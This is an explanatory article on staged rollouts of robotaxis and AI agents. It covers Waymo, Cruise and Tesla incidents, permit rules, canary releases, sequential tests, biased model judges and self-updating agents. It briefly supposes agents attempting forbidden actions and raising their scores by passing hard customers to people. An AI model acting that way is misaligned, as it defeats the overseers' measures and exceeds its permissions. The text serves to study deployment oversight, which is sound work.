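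On 12 November 2025 Waymo began offering freeway trips to some paying riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area. Executives said they had spent more than a year testing with employees and their guests, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cited millions of freeway miles but didn't give the number of lane closures or emergency scenes the cars had encountered.

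#### Construction zones

About five months later, in April and May 2026, Waymo cars in Arizona and California failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes a couple whose car drove through a construction zone in May, pursued by police, before leaving the highway and pulling over. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reported that Waymo stopped freeway service that month in all four areas that had it (the original three and Miami). In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars to correct the software. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, its cars were back on freeways in July.

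On 5 November three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV told KQED that these incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then suspended commercial freeway rides everywhere and went back to testing with specialists at the wheel.

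Employees had ridden on freeways for 22 months before the public did, yet either their rides didn't reveal the fault or Waymo didn't fix it. One likely reason is that full freeway closures are uncommon and often happen at night, so trips by a few employees would have encountered few of them. The total number of construction zones the fleet had passed was also a poor guide to how the cars would handle freeway closures. In May Waymo said its cars handled more than 10,000 construction zones a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, but that figure doesn't separate streets from freeways. A car on a city street can pass a row of cones slowly and stop if the way ahead is unclear, while a car on a freeway has to detect from a distance that the cones close the whole lane.

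The return to service in July is harder to defend than the first opening, because by then Waymo knew exactly which situation to test. Before returning, the corrected software should have handled a large number of real freeway closures correctly, with a specialist ready to take over. Waymo hasn't published the condition it used. It also expanded freeway service again soon afterwards. Austin wasn't among the four areas with freeway service in May, but Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* lists it among the five in November.

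Containment worked better. Waymo could withdraw from freeways and keep the rest of the service running, since most trips can also be made more slowly on ordinary streets. No one was hurt in the Burlingame incident and no car hit anything, so a gate based only on crashes would have let the rollout continue, even though three cars had driven into a place where people were working.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

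Waymo's main evidence of safety is a comparison of crash rates. Analysts take the crashes that police recorded for human drivers in the same areas, divide them by the miles those drivers covered, and multiply the rate by the miles Waymo drove. The result is the number of crashes one would expect if people had driven those miles:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes ÷ expected human crashes)

*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that Waymo's cars in Phoenix had 0.58 injury crashes per million miles through December 2025, compared with Waymo's estimate of 1.98 for human drivers. The rate for Waymo's cars is about 71% lower.

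Waymo has to report even tiny bumps to the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while people often don't report minor crashes to anyone. In about 40% of Waymo's Phoenix collisions, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. A raw comparison with human drivers would therefore make Waymo look worse than it is.

Analysts have dealt with this in two ways. Waymo raises the count of injury crashes for human drivers, using a 32% correction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, instead lowers the count for driverless cars. For its study *Rise of the machines*, researchers read the description of each driverless crash and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to police. Only 22% of the crashes met this test or were classed as "maybe".

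| Comparison | Miles | Driverless crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: any injury | 271.3 million | About 185 | About 1,026 | 82% | 79–84% |
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 271.3 million | About 3 | About 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| IIHS: police-reportable | About 50 million | 64 | About 200 | 68% | 59–75% |

Clubic gives Waymo's reductions as percentages and as crashes avoided (841 with any injury, 55 serious), and the counts in the first two rows are calculated from those figures. The 64 crashes come from IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The intervals come from a simple calculation that accounts for chance variation in the number of driverless crashes but treats the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

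An error in the benchmark could affect the result more than chance. Without the 32% correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% but would still be about 73% if 32% is the share of crashes that go unreported, or about 76% if it is the amount added to the count. The IIHS, which has no stake in Waymo and used another method, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Waymo has also put its methods through peer review. A paper accepted by *Traffic Injury Prevention* and summarised in Waymo (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and reported fewer serious injuries and safer interactions with pedestrians and cyclists.

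Waymo's cars therefore probably injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers on the streets where they have operated. The studies provide little evidence about other roads, because Waymo's comparison covers only city streets and the IIHS study ended in 2024, before the public could ride on freeways. Interstates and other freeways account for 22% of police-recorded crashes involving human drivers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper adds that driverless cars often travel empty. A collision injures fewer people when the car is empty, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving.

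#### Differences between cities

The average also combines cities with different results. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below it in Los Angeles, but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, although the sample there was small. A company that predicted its San Francisco crash rate from its Phoenix figures would have been far too optimistic.

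Deployments in new cities produce very little evidence about severe crashes. Waymo's June 2026 figures for Atlanta show no crashes with serious or fatal injuries, while an average driver would be expected to have about 1.2 over the same distance. But an average driver would also have none about 30% of the time, so this encouraging result can't show that Waymo's cars prevent serious crashes in Atlanta.

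Fatal crashes are so rare that even Waymo's whole fleet hasn't yet driven enough miles to analyse them separately. Individual deaths are also hard to interpret. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Phoenix ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him and drove off. The death appears in Waymo's federal record, though nothing in the report indicates that the Waymo car caused it.

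#### Rates and totals

The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, but its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year because it had more cars on the road. If each mile replaces one that a person would have driven, the growth probably prevents injuries overall. But the miles its cars drive empty to pick-ups add traffic that private cars would not have created.

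Crash rates also leave out near misses. In June 2026 CNN found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis had allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights, driving into oncoming traffic or passing within inches of pedestrians. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of rides are uneventful. At 500,000 rides a week, there can be hundreds of incidents even if nearly all rides are uneventful. A list of incidents doesn't show how often they happen, but it can reveal a type of error that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

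### School buses and floods

In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because they had passed school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Drivers must stop for these buses because children may be crossing the road. The Austin school district had counted around 20 cases, some of them after Waymo had updated the software. A recall of this kind is usually a software update, so the company could correct the whole fleet without bringing any cars in.

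Waymo had passed every stage in Austin before it found this fault. School buses stop for children only at certain hours on school days, so a service that opens in a city in July can go through weeks of testing without encountering a stopped bus. Cameras on the buses, which came from outside the company, revealed the problem. An operator could do better by requiring a minimum number of encounters with each important hazard before the next stage, even if that means waiting until September.

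Waymo's cars have also had trouble with flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove into it. The same day, Waymo narrowed the operating domain of all 3,791 affected cars to exclude more conditions that carried a high risk of flooding on faster roads. A month later, several of its cars encountered floodwater in Atlanta, at least one had to be recovered, and the company suspended service in the city.

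An operator can reliably keep its cars off a freeway by removing it from their map, but keeping them out of floodwater depends on someone or something detecting the water first. A limit on weather is therefore only as reliable as the forecasts and sensors behind it. Cars that run the same software also share its faults, unlike human drivers, who each have their own bad habits. Federal regulators estimated that the flooding defect was present in 100% of the recalled cars.

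### Cruise

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission sharply expanded Cruise's operating domain by allowing it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Waymo received similar permission. City officials had objected that driverless cars were getting in the way of fire crews and police. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to a request from the California Department of Motor Vehicles to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

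On 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. It had misclassified the collision. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible because it clears the road, but here it added to her injuries.

The smaller fleet limited how many such accidents could happen, but no stage had prepared the car for this one. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to deploy its cars and to test them without a driver, and accused the company of misrepresenting their safety. Officials said Cruise had not at first shown them the part of the video where the car dragged the woman. The people who decide whether a rollout can proceed need honest evidence, and regulators who learn about failures mainly from the company can't tell when it has left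 something out. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Tesla

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 to invited riders, in a limited area and with an employee in each car to monitor it. That November, it still had employees in its cars in Austin and the Bay Area. In January 2026, it began removing the employees from its Austin cars, starting with a few.

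Running some cars with monitors and others without limits the early risk and allows a comparison. But if a monitor stops a car just before it hits a cyclist, that failure does not appear in the crash record, so the crash rate of cars with monitors is a poor guide to how they would do without them. The useful figure is how often monitors stepped in to prevent harm, per mile, on the roads where the company now plans to run cars without them.

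Later in 2026, Tesla launched the Cybercab, a car built as a robotaxi, in Austin. NHTSA opened an investigation one day later, according to the Los Angeles Times. An investigation isn't a finding of fault, and one day of service is too little to judge the Cybercab's crash rate.

### Permits that require stages

#### California

Under California's rules, revised in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets a minimum of 50,000 miles in each testing phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also submit a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations.

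Few companies reach the final permit stage. A California State Assembly committee found that 36 companies held permits to test with a driver, six had received permits to test without a driver, and three had received permits to deploy with no human driver. Cruise had since lost its permit.

The mileage condition is easy to meet. Waymo's fleet covers more than four million miles a week, so it drives 50,000 in about two hours, while a newcomer with ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would need 50 days. Human drivers in Phoenix average about 0.1 injury crashes in 50,000 miles, so a car several times more dangerous than a person could easily finish the phase without hurting anyone. Meeting the condition can show that a company is able to run its cars on public roads for a while, and the driving exposes faults that occur every few hundred or thousand miles.

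Where the miles are driven also matters. FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* describes draft rules that required truck makers to spread their miles across the whole intended operating domain. Without this requirement, a company could drive all its miles on one dry, empty road and then apply for a permit that covers rain and rush hour.

The safety case is supposed to cover what the miles driven can't show, but the standard for judging it is vague. The rules refer to "unreasonable risk" without defining it, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech points out. This lets officials consider new kinds of evidence, but companies can't know in advance what will be enough, and the public can't check whether officials held two companies to the same standard.

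A second agency, the utilities commission, controls passenger service. CBS News reported that Waymo still needed the commission's approval to carry passengers in San Diego after the DMV had allowed it to drive in more of the state. In a letter dated 14 August, the commission's staff issued their decision on Waymo's passenger safety plan for the wider area and on a new vehicle (Huneycutt, 2026). Waymo opened its San Diego service to the public 18 days later.

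The revised rules also let the DMV restrict the size of a fleet or the places, speeds and weather in which it operates. In 2023 the department had to ask Cruise to reduce its fleet, and later suspended its driverless permits. In November 2026 it used the new rules to ban Waymo from freeways while leaving the rest of the service running. A narrow restriction is easier to impose early, because officials don't have to shut down a whole business over a fault in one part of its operating domain. The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It hasn't said how many closures the cars must handle correctly.

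#### Texas

Texas has let companies decide how to stage their deployments. A 2017 law allowed driverless cars on public roads without a special state permit, as long as they had insurance and a recording device and could obey traffic laws. A 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless service. To get it, a company must certify that its cars meet certain conditions, such as being able to reach a safe state if the driving system fails, and give the authorities a plan for dealing with emergency crews. The state can suspend the authorisation if the cars endanger the public.

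The Texas approach lets a careful company move as fast as its evidence allows, without collecting miles just to meet a paperwork requirement, but it also relies on each company to decide when its evidence is good enough. Tesla could remove monitors in Austin in January 2026 on its own judgement, whereas California would have required a driverless testing permit first.

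## How a canary release works

In a canary release, an operator can run the old and new versions of an agent at the same time and assign users to them at random. Holidays, bad weather and busy hours then affect both groups alike, so if the results differ by more than chance would explain, the new version is the likely cause. The old version provides the baseline, whereas analysts judging a driverless car have to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed over the same miles.

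The operator takes five steps:

1. Choose what to divide: single requests, sessions, users or whole organisations.
2. Assign a small share to the new version at random and keep a control group on the old one.
3. Run both versions at the same time.
4. Compare them on a few measures chosen beforehand.
5. Widen the release, hold it at its present size or roll it back.

Google's engineers warn against the simpler approach of replacing the old version everywhere and comparing results before and after. If a new prescription agent starts on 1 January and pharmacists query more of its renewals, the increase may be due to the agent or to many patients changing insurers that day.

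### What to divide

The unit of assignment is whatever is assigned entirely to one version. A website can assign each request separately if the requests don't depend on each other. An agent usually makes many requests during one task, so if each were assigned separately, the old version might ask a patient about side effects and the new version might approve the prescription renewal without the answer. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes how streaming companies assign whole devices.

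| Unit | Suits | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One-step jobs, such as classifying a message | A task needs several requests |
| Session | Tasks that finish in one sitting | The agent remembers the user next time |
| User or device | Agents with a memory of each user | Users share records, calendars or budgets |
| Organisation or site | Agents that work on shared systems | There are too few organisations to compare |

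Larger units supply less information from the same number of tasks, because tasks from one user or clinic tend to go well or badly together. Statisticians use this approximation:

effective number of tasks = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

N is the total number of tasks, m is the number per unit and ρ is the correlation between tasks in the same unit. Suppose 20 clinics supply 1,000 tasks each and the correlation is only 0.01. The 20,000 tasks then provide about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. An operator who ignores this will mistake differences between clinics for statistically significant differences between versions.

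A common way to assign users is to turn each user's ID into a random-looking number from 0 to 99. In a 5% rollout, users with numbers 0 to 4 get the new version and keep it on every visit. Including the release name in the calculation gives users a new number for each release, so the same people don't test every version.

The operator should also check that each group has its intended size. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) cites an experiment in which data processing mistakenly removed users of the new version, and their chance of removal depended on their results. Similarly, if an agent's crash also destroyed its log, the worst tasks would disappear from the comparison, and the only sign might be that the canary group was smaller than intended.

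### What to measure

The overall failure rate is a weighted average of the two versions' rates:

overall rate = s × canary's rate + (1 − s) × control's rate

A canary affects the overall failure rate in proportion to its share of the traffic. Google's 5% canary failed on 20% of requests but added only one percentage point to overall failures. This dilution protects users, but it also hides the fault from an engineer who watches only the total. Smaller faults are even harder to see. If the error rate doubles from 1% to 2% in a 5% canary, the overall rate rises from 1% to 1.05%. The operator therefore has to record results separately for each version.

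Google's engineers recommend perhaps a dozen measures at most, ranked by how well they reflect problems that users would notice. They advise against judging a canary by processor use, for example, because it can rise without harming anyone. Operators who get too many false alarms start to ignore the canary or switch it off. Each extra measure also makes a false alarm by chance more likely. With twelve independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46%.

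The canary also needs to run under ordinary conditions. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a release at three in the morning may look fine until traffic rises later in the day. Google's engineers strongly advise running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system Google built to automate the comparison. The system evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The release software specifies which machines run the new version, which serve as the control group and what period to compare. The service needs at least five minutes of data. It then runs checks, such as whether the canary's crash rate is significantly higher than the control group's, and returns PASS or FAIL. If any check fails, the whole evaluation fails. The release software uses the result to select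 the next step, such as continuing the rollout, rolling back or alerting a person.

The service can also compare systems that the new version affects indirectly. A change to the part of a website that users see may overload the servers behind it, so engineers can compare the servers that receive the canary's traffic with those that receive the control group's. For a prescription agent, engineers would compare the pharmacies that handle each version's renewals as well as the agent's own error logs.

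The service checks whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the current version, and Davidovič and Beyer stress that it doesn't try to establish absolute health. That is sensible for a website whose current version everyone already accepts. For a safety-critical agent, the operator also needs a fixed limit on harm, because if both versions injure one patient in 1,000, the new one passes the comparison.

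The service also learns what is normal for each system and ignores failures that occur there routinely. This reduces false alarms, but if an engineer keeps retrying a dangerous release, the service eventually classifies the dangerous behaviour as normal. An operator of a safety-critical agent should require a person to explain each failed check before anyone retries the release.

### Repeated looks

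Operators want to check a canary constantly so that they can stop a bad one early, but ordinary statistical tests aren't reliable when used this way. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the operator looks once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Every further look increases the probability that a random fluctuation will exceed the significance threshold. An operator who keeps looking long enough is certain to see a "significant" difference between two identical versions.

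Netflix's engineers found their developers repeatedly testing canary data as it arrived. To measure the effect, *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) simulated 100 canaries in which the two versions were identical. Tests were applied after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 from each version. Two ordinary tests, each set to a 5% false-alarm rate, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 runs. The paper's sequential test, designed to remain valid however often the data are checked, raised none.

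Repeated testing doesn't always inflate the false alarm rate so much. In 10,000 simulations with counts of events, Lindon and Malek recorded 654 false alarms when they used an ordinary test repeatedly, compared with the 500 expected at a 5% rate. A sequential test produced 37.

Checking the results only once would also avoid the problem, but users would stay on a faulty version until the scheduled check. In one Netflix canary, the new version made films slower to start, and the sequential test detected this in about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped films from playing on some devices, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more. These speeds depend on Netflix's enormous traffic, and the test would take far longer for an agent that handles a few hundred tasks a day.

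### A sequential test in full

Lindon, who works at Netflix, and Malek developed a test that needs only a list of failures and the version each one came from. Suppose that the canary and the control group are the same size. If the versions are equally reliable, each new failure is as likely to come from one as from the other, like a coin toss. The operator calculates:

odds = 2ⁿ × a! × b! ÷ (n + 1)!

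Here a is the number of failures in the canary, b is the number in the control group, and n is the total. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. The odds compare the hypothesis that the versions differ with the hypothesis that they are the same. This form of the formula treats every possible difference as equally plausible at the start.

The odds start at 1. The operator chooses an acceptable chance of a false alarm, u, and stops when the odds reach 1/u, which is 20 for a 5% chance.

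Suppose that all the failures come from the canary. After four the odds are 3.2, after six they are 9.1 and after seven they are 16. The eighth takes them to 28.4, so the operator stops and rolls back. If some failures also come from the control group, the canary has to produce more before the odds reach 20:

| Failures in the control group | Failures in the canary needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
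| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 29 |

The operator can check the odds after every failure because they behave like a gambler's money in a fair game. Suppose three failures have come from the canary and one from the control group, which gives odds of 0.8. If the next failure comes from the canary, the odds rise to 1.07, and if it comes from the control group, they fall to 0.53. When the two versions are equally reliable, these outcomes are equally likely, so the odds stay at 0.8 on average. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long she plays. The operator's chance of ever raising a false alarm is also at most one in 20.

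Changes in traffic don't invalidate the test if they affect both groups alike. If use doubles in the evening, failures double in both groups, so the next failure is still equally likely to come from either. For groups of different sizes, the operator replaces 2ⁿ with 1 ÷ [sᵃ(1 − s)ᵇ], where s is the canary's share of the combined traffic, and a and b are the numbers of failures in the canary and control groups. With a 5% canary, 19 out of 20 failures should come from the control group if both versions fail at the same rate, so the first two failures would be enough to stop the release if both came from the canary.

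In Lindon and Malek's case study of a streaming company, the same method took less than a second to detect a bug that affected about 60% of devices. Because a broken program may be unable to report its own failure, the engineers counted successful starts, which fell in the canary. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) describes another streaming test, which used calls to customer support. The new version crashed during playback, and the test detected the difference in calls almost immediately.

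A sequential test is still slow to detect rare failures. The invented nationwide agent injures one patient in 10,000. If the canary and the control group each receive 10,000 requests a month, the test would take an average of eight months and eight injured patients to stop the release, even if the old version injured nobody. Sequential tests are therefore most useful with frequent warning signs, such as renewals that a pharmacist queries, and only if those signs become more common when patients are in danger.

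#### When a canary passes

Even if the test detects no difference, the new version may still be worse than the old one, because a small canary may have too little data to reveal it. Lindon and colleagues added a second stopping rule for this reason. The developer sets a tolerance, the largest difference she considers unimportant, and the canary passes once the data show with the required confidence that the real difference is smaller.

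Suppose a canary compares how long two versions of an agent take to answer, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. The test must show that, for any time limit, the share of answers that meet it differs by less than ten points between the versions. By Lindon and colleagues' formula, this takes at most about 13,000 answers from each version at 95% confidence, or about 330,000 if the tolerance is two points. With 1,000 answers a day from each version, the canary could last about two weeks at the ten-point tolerance and about 11 months at the two-point tolerance.

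The rule covers the whole range of results because averages can hide harm. Two versions of an emergency triage agent could have the same average response time while one occasionally takes ten minutes. Netflix's engineers had a milder form of this problem with films that took very long to start. Where the average is a suitable measure, the operator can shorten the test by correcting for known differences between users or devices. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* demonstrates this on a streaming canary.

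If the test has neither raised an alarm nor shown that the difference is small, the operator should hold the release where it is or return to the old version. The operator decides separately, as part of the ramp schedule, how far to widen the release after a pass.

### What changes for agents

#### Long tasks

A web request takes less than a second, while an agent's task may take days. Suppose both versions fail on 5% of tasks, but the new one finishes each task in one day and the old one in two. If each starts 1,000 tasks on Monday morning, the new version will have about 50 failures by Tuesday evening and the old version none. A sequential test on these counts would stop the release, even though the new version differs only in being faster. The operator can avoid this by giving every task the same time to finish before counting it, while still responding immediately to any serious injury.

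Some ordinary software faults have a similar delay. When a program gradually uses up a device's memory, some devices crash within minutes and others after hours. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) presents a sequential method for such cases. In a real canary that divided devices equally between two versions, the method detected an increase in these crashes almost immediately because enough devices crashed early. But an agent's mistake may give no early sign. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* points out that a small error at the start of a task can lead to a harmful action much later.

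A canary should last at least as long as the agent's longest common tasks. If those tasks take a week and canaries can't overlap, the operator can update the agent at most once a week.

#### Failures that are hard to recognise

A web server that fails usually returns an error code, but an agent can give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one, and may answer the same question differently the next time. Its results therefore have to be judged, often by another language model when there are thousands of tasks.

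These judges make many mistakes. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, compared model judges with the majority verdict of three specialists at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. With automatically tuned instructions, the judges matched that verdict in 73% to 89% of cases, depending on the question.

Errors of this size can hide a serious fault. Suppose the agent's real failure rate doubles from 5% to 10%, and a judge is right 75% of the time about both good and bad answers. The measured failure rates will be 27.5% and 30%. The doubling then looks like an increase of about a tenth, and the canary needs much more data to detect it. The operator can reduce the problem by having people check a random sample of answers from both versions without knowing which version produced each one.

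The operator should count at most one failure per task, or one per user if the agent carries mistakes over from task to task. Otherwise, an agent that tries the same forbidden action eight times may log eight failures for one mistake, enough to stop a release in the example above.

#### Memory

Many agents keep notes about users between sessions. If a canary agent wrongly records that a patient has no allergies, the old version may read that note after a rollback and repeat the mistake. The patient is back in the control group, but her results still reflect the new version. An operator can keep separate notes for each version or mark each note with the version that wrote it. Undoing an agent's actions includes restoring the earlier notes as well as switching versions.

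Memory can also make the comparison unfair from the start. An old version with a year of notes about its users has an advantage over a new one that begins with none. Both versions should start with copies of the same notes.

#### Shared systems

Comparing the canary group with the control group assumes that what happens to one doesn't affect the other. Statisticians call a breach of this assumption interference. Google's engineers warn that a bad canary can harm the control group if both depend on the same equipment. Agents make interference more likely because they send messages, book appointments and change records that other people use.

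Suppose a new prescription agent sends pharmacists far more questions than the old one. The pharmacists fall behind on renewals in both groups, so late renewals rise from 2% to 6% in the canary and from 2% to 5% in the control group. The groups then differ by only one percentage point, although the new version has more than doubled the rate in both.

Interference can also make a useless change look good. If the new version marks every renewal as urgent, pharmacists will handle those renewals first. In a 5% canary, late renewals might disappear from the canary group while the late rate in the control group rises only from 2% to 2.1%. After full release, every renewal would be marked urgent, so the advantage would disappear.

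Assigning whole pharmacies instead of patients would prevent most of this, but would leave fewer units to compare. The operator should also compare measures of the shared system, such as the length of the pharmacists' queue, with their levels before the canary started. Before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence, but here they can reveal harm that has reached both groups.

### Freezing the version under test

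A canary tells the operator about a particular version, so that version has to stay the same. This is hard to ensure with agents that rewrite their own instructions or tools as they gain experience. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a procedure for them:

- The agent proposes a change, and the operator freezes the result as a candidate. Its model, instructions, memory, tools and permissions all count as part of the version.
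- The operator tests it on new cases that played no part in its design. It must improve on at least one chosen measure and must not become materially worse on any protected one.
- It must also obey fixed rules, such as limits on what data it may read. A high score can't compensate for breaking one.
- It then enters a canary with limits on its permissions as well as its traffic. The operator can restrict its users, types of tool, number of tool calls, data, running time and spending.
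- Any change during the canary creates a new candidate, which needs new tests. The operator may make an exception only with a separately justified method for learning during use.

The canary also needs a written condition for stopping and someone with the authority to stop it. Limits on permissions matter because a traffic limit does little to contain a single very harmful action. An agent that serves 1% of a bank's customers but can access every account could still harm every account.

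Nubank's experience shows why a new model should count as a new candidate. When the bank moved an agent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up a customer's data before answering, because its instructions had never explicitly told it to and only GPT-4.1 had inferred that it should. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by adding one instruction, and they put every change of model through the same evaluation as a change of instructions.

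The proposal also deals with slow decline over many updates. If each version may be one percentage point worse than the one before, ten updates can pass their canaries and leave the agent ten points worse. The operator therefore compares each new version's protected abilities with those of a fixed reference version. Replacing the reference requires its own test, and the allowed losses add up. If the latest version may be two points worse than its reference, and each of three earlier reference changes allowed a one-point loss, the total loss can't exceed five points.

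#### The cost of checking the judge

The paper's simulation tests what happens when the judge favours the new version. Harmful candidates lowered performance by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the judge's bias added up to 0.25 to their scores. At the highest bias, they seemed to improve performance by 0.15, above the pass mark of 0.05. A procedure that used the judge's scores unchecked accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, while one that first measured the judge's bias against a more reliable evaluation accepted none.

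This protection requires a lot of data. With 5,000 cases each for testing and for measuring the bias, the careful procedure accepted only 53% to 76% of the useful candidates. For the first candidate, with two measures and a real effect 0.1 above the pass mark, the paper's planning formula requires about 16,000 test cases and 62,000 bias cases per measure if both get an equal share of the margin. The formula is deliberately cautious, but if people had to evaluate even a tenth of those cases, few operators could afford it for every update. The simulation used no real agents, so the procedure remains untested in practice.

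Freezing memory is also awkward for an agent that is supposed to remember its users. It may work to freeze only the rules for what the agent stores and how it uses its notes, and let it keep adding ordinary notes about individual users. The operator would then have to watch whether results change as the notes accumulate.

### Customer-support agents at Nubank

Nubank has used canaries with agents that answer customers and take some actions for them. Gupta and colleagues describe starting new versions at 1–5% of traffic while watching four measures:

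- the share of problems solved without a human agent
- how likely customers are to recommend the service, asked straight after the conversation
- how often the agent passes a conversation to a person
- the error rate

The agent with the longest published history helps customers whose bank card hasn't arrived. It can check the delivery and order a replacement. The team first had model judges score variants offline and excluded the unpromising ones. It then launched ten variants, each at 1% of traffic, and later raised the share. Variants that failed less offline generally had more satisfied customers live, so the offline tests were a useful first screen.

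The team compared five agents with earlier systems. All figures are in percentage points:

| Agent | Change in problems solved without a person | Change in recommendation score | Recommendation score compared with expert human agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +2.9 | +40 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +4.8 | +38.3 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +29 | +37 | −10 |
| Product explanation | −1.5 | +12.3 | −6.2 |
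| Credit limit | +7.5 | +4.5 | −7.1 |

These are large gains, though the published table gives no margins of error. The card-delivery agent's baseline was also fairly weak, because its first version could only search help articles and transfer customers to a person. Much of its improvement may come from giving it tools to solve the problem.

Gupta and colleagues point out that improving one of the first two measures can worsen the other. An agent can raise its recommendation score by passing difficult or angry customers to people, which lowers the share of cases it solves alone. Tracking both reveals this. Neither measure shows whether the agent's answers were correct. A customer who hears that her card will arrive on Friday may give a high score on Wednesday, before she can find out whether that is true.

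For this reason, limiting what the agents can do matters at least as much as limiting them to 1% of traffic. Nubank doesn't let them make unconstrained or irrevocable decisions about credit or debt. Its engineers also design every tool so that repeating a command has no further effect, because a model may retry a command without confirmation that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, an agent that placed the same replacement order three times could send a customer three cards.

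## Who goes first: volunteers and vetted users

Most users in a canary release did not choose to be in it. An operator can instead ask for volunteers or give vetted access, which means choosing early users for their trustworthiness or need.

| Early users | What the operator gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | An estimate that holds for everyone | Users' agreement, and control over who they are |
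| Volunteers | Users who accept the risk | A group that resembles later users |
| Vetted users | Less misuse, and a head start for defenders | Evidence about ordinary users |

### What the choice does to the evidence

Suppose an agent that manages email makes a harmful mistake in 1% of tasks for experienced users and 5% for beginners, and 80% of users are beginners. A random sample of users would show harmful mistakes in about 4.2% of tasks. If 80% of the volunteers are experienced, the same agent makes harmful mistakes in only 1.8% of their tasks.

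The operator can correct for this if it recorded each volunteer's experience:

estimated rate = Σ (group's share of all users × failure rate in that group)

Here that gives 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%. The correction fails if no beginners volunteered, and it can't adjust for differences nobody recorded. For example, volunteers may watch the agent more closely than later users will.

Asking a random sample for permission brings back much of the self-selection bias. If an operator invites 1,000 people at random and 100 accept, the results describe the kind of person who accepts. The operator can still randomly assign those 100 to the old or new version, which makes the comparison valid for volunteers but not necessarily for all users.

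Vetting helps when a user could turn the agent against other people. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and ten of them plan to misuse it. A check that rejects nine of those ten and 5% of honest applicants would admit one attacker and turn away about 500 honest people. Turning away that many isn't justified for an agent that books meetings, but it may be for one that can break into a hospital's computers.

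### Volunteers for a browser agent

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan try a web browser agent that reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms for the user. Volunteers joined a waitlist. According to *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the company wanted people who were comfortable with an AI acting for them and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

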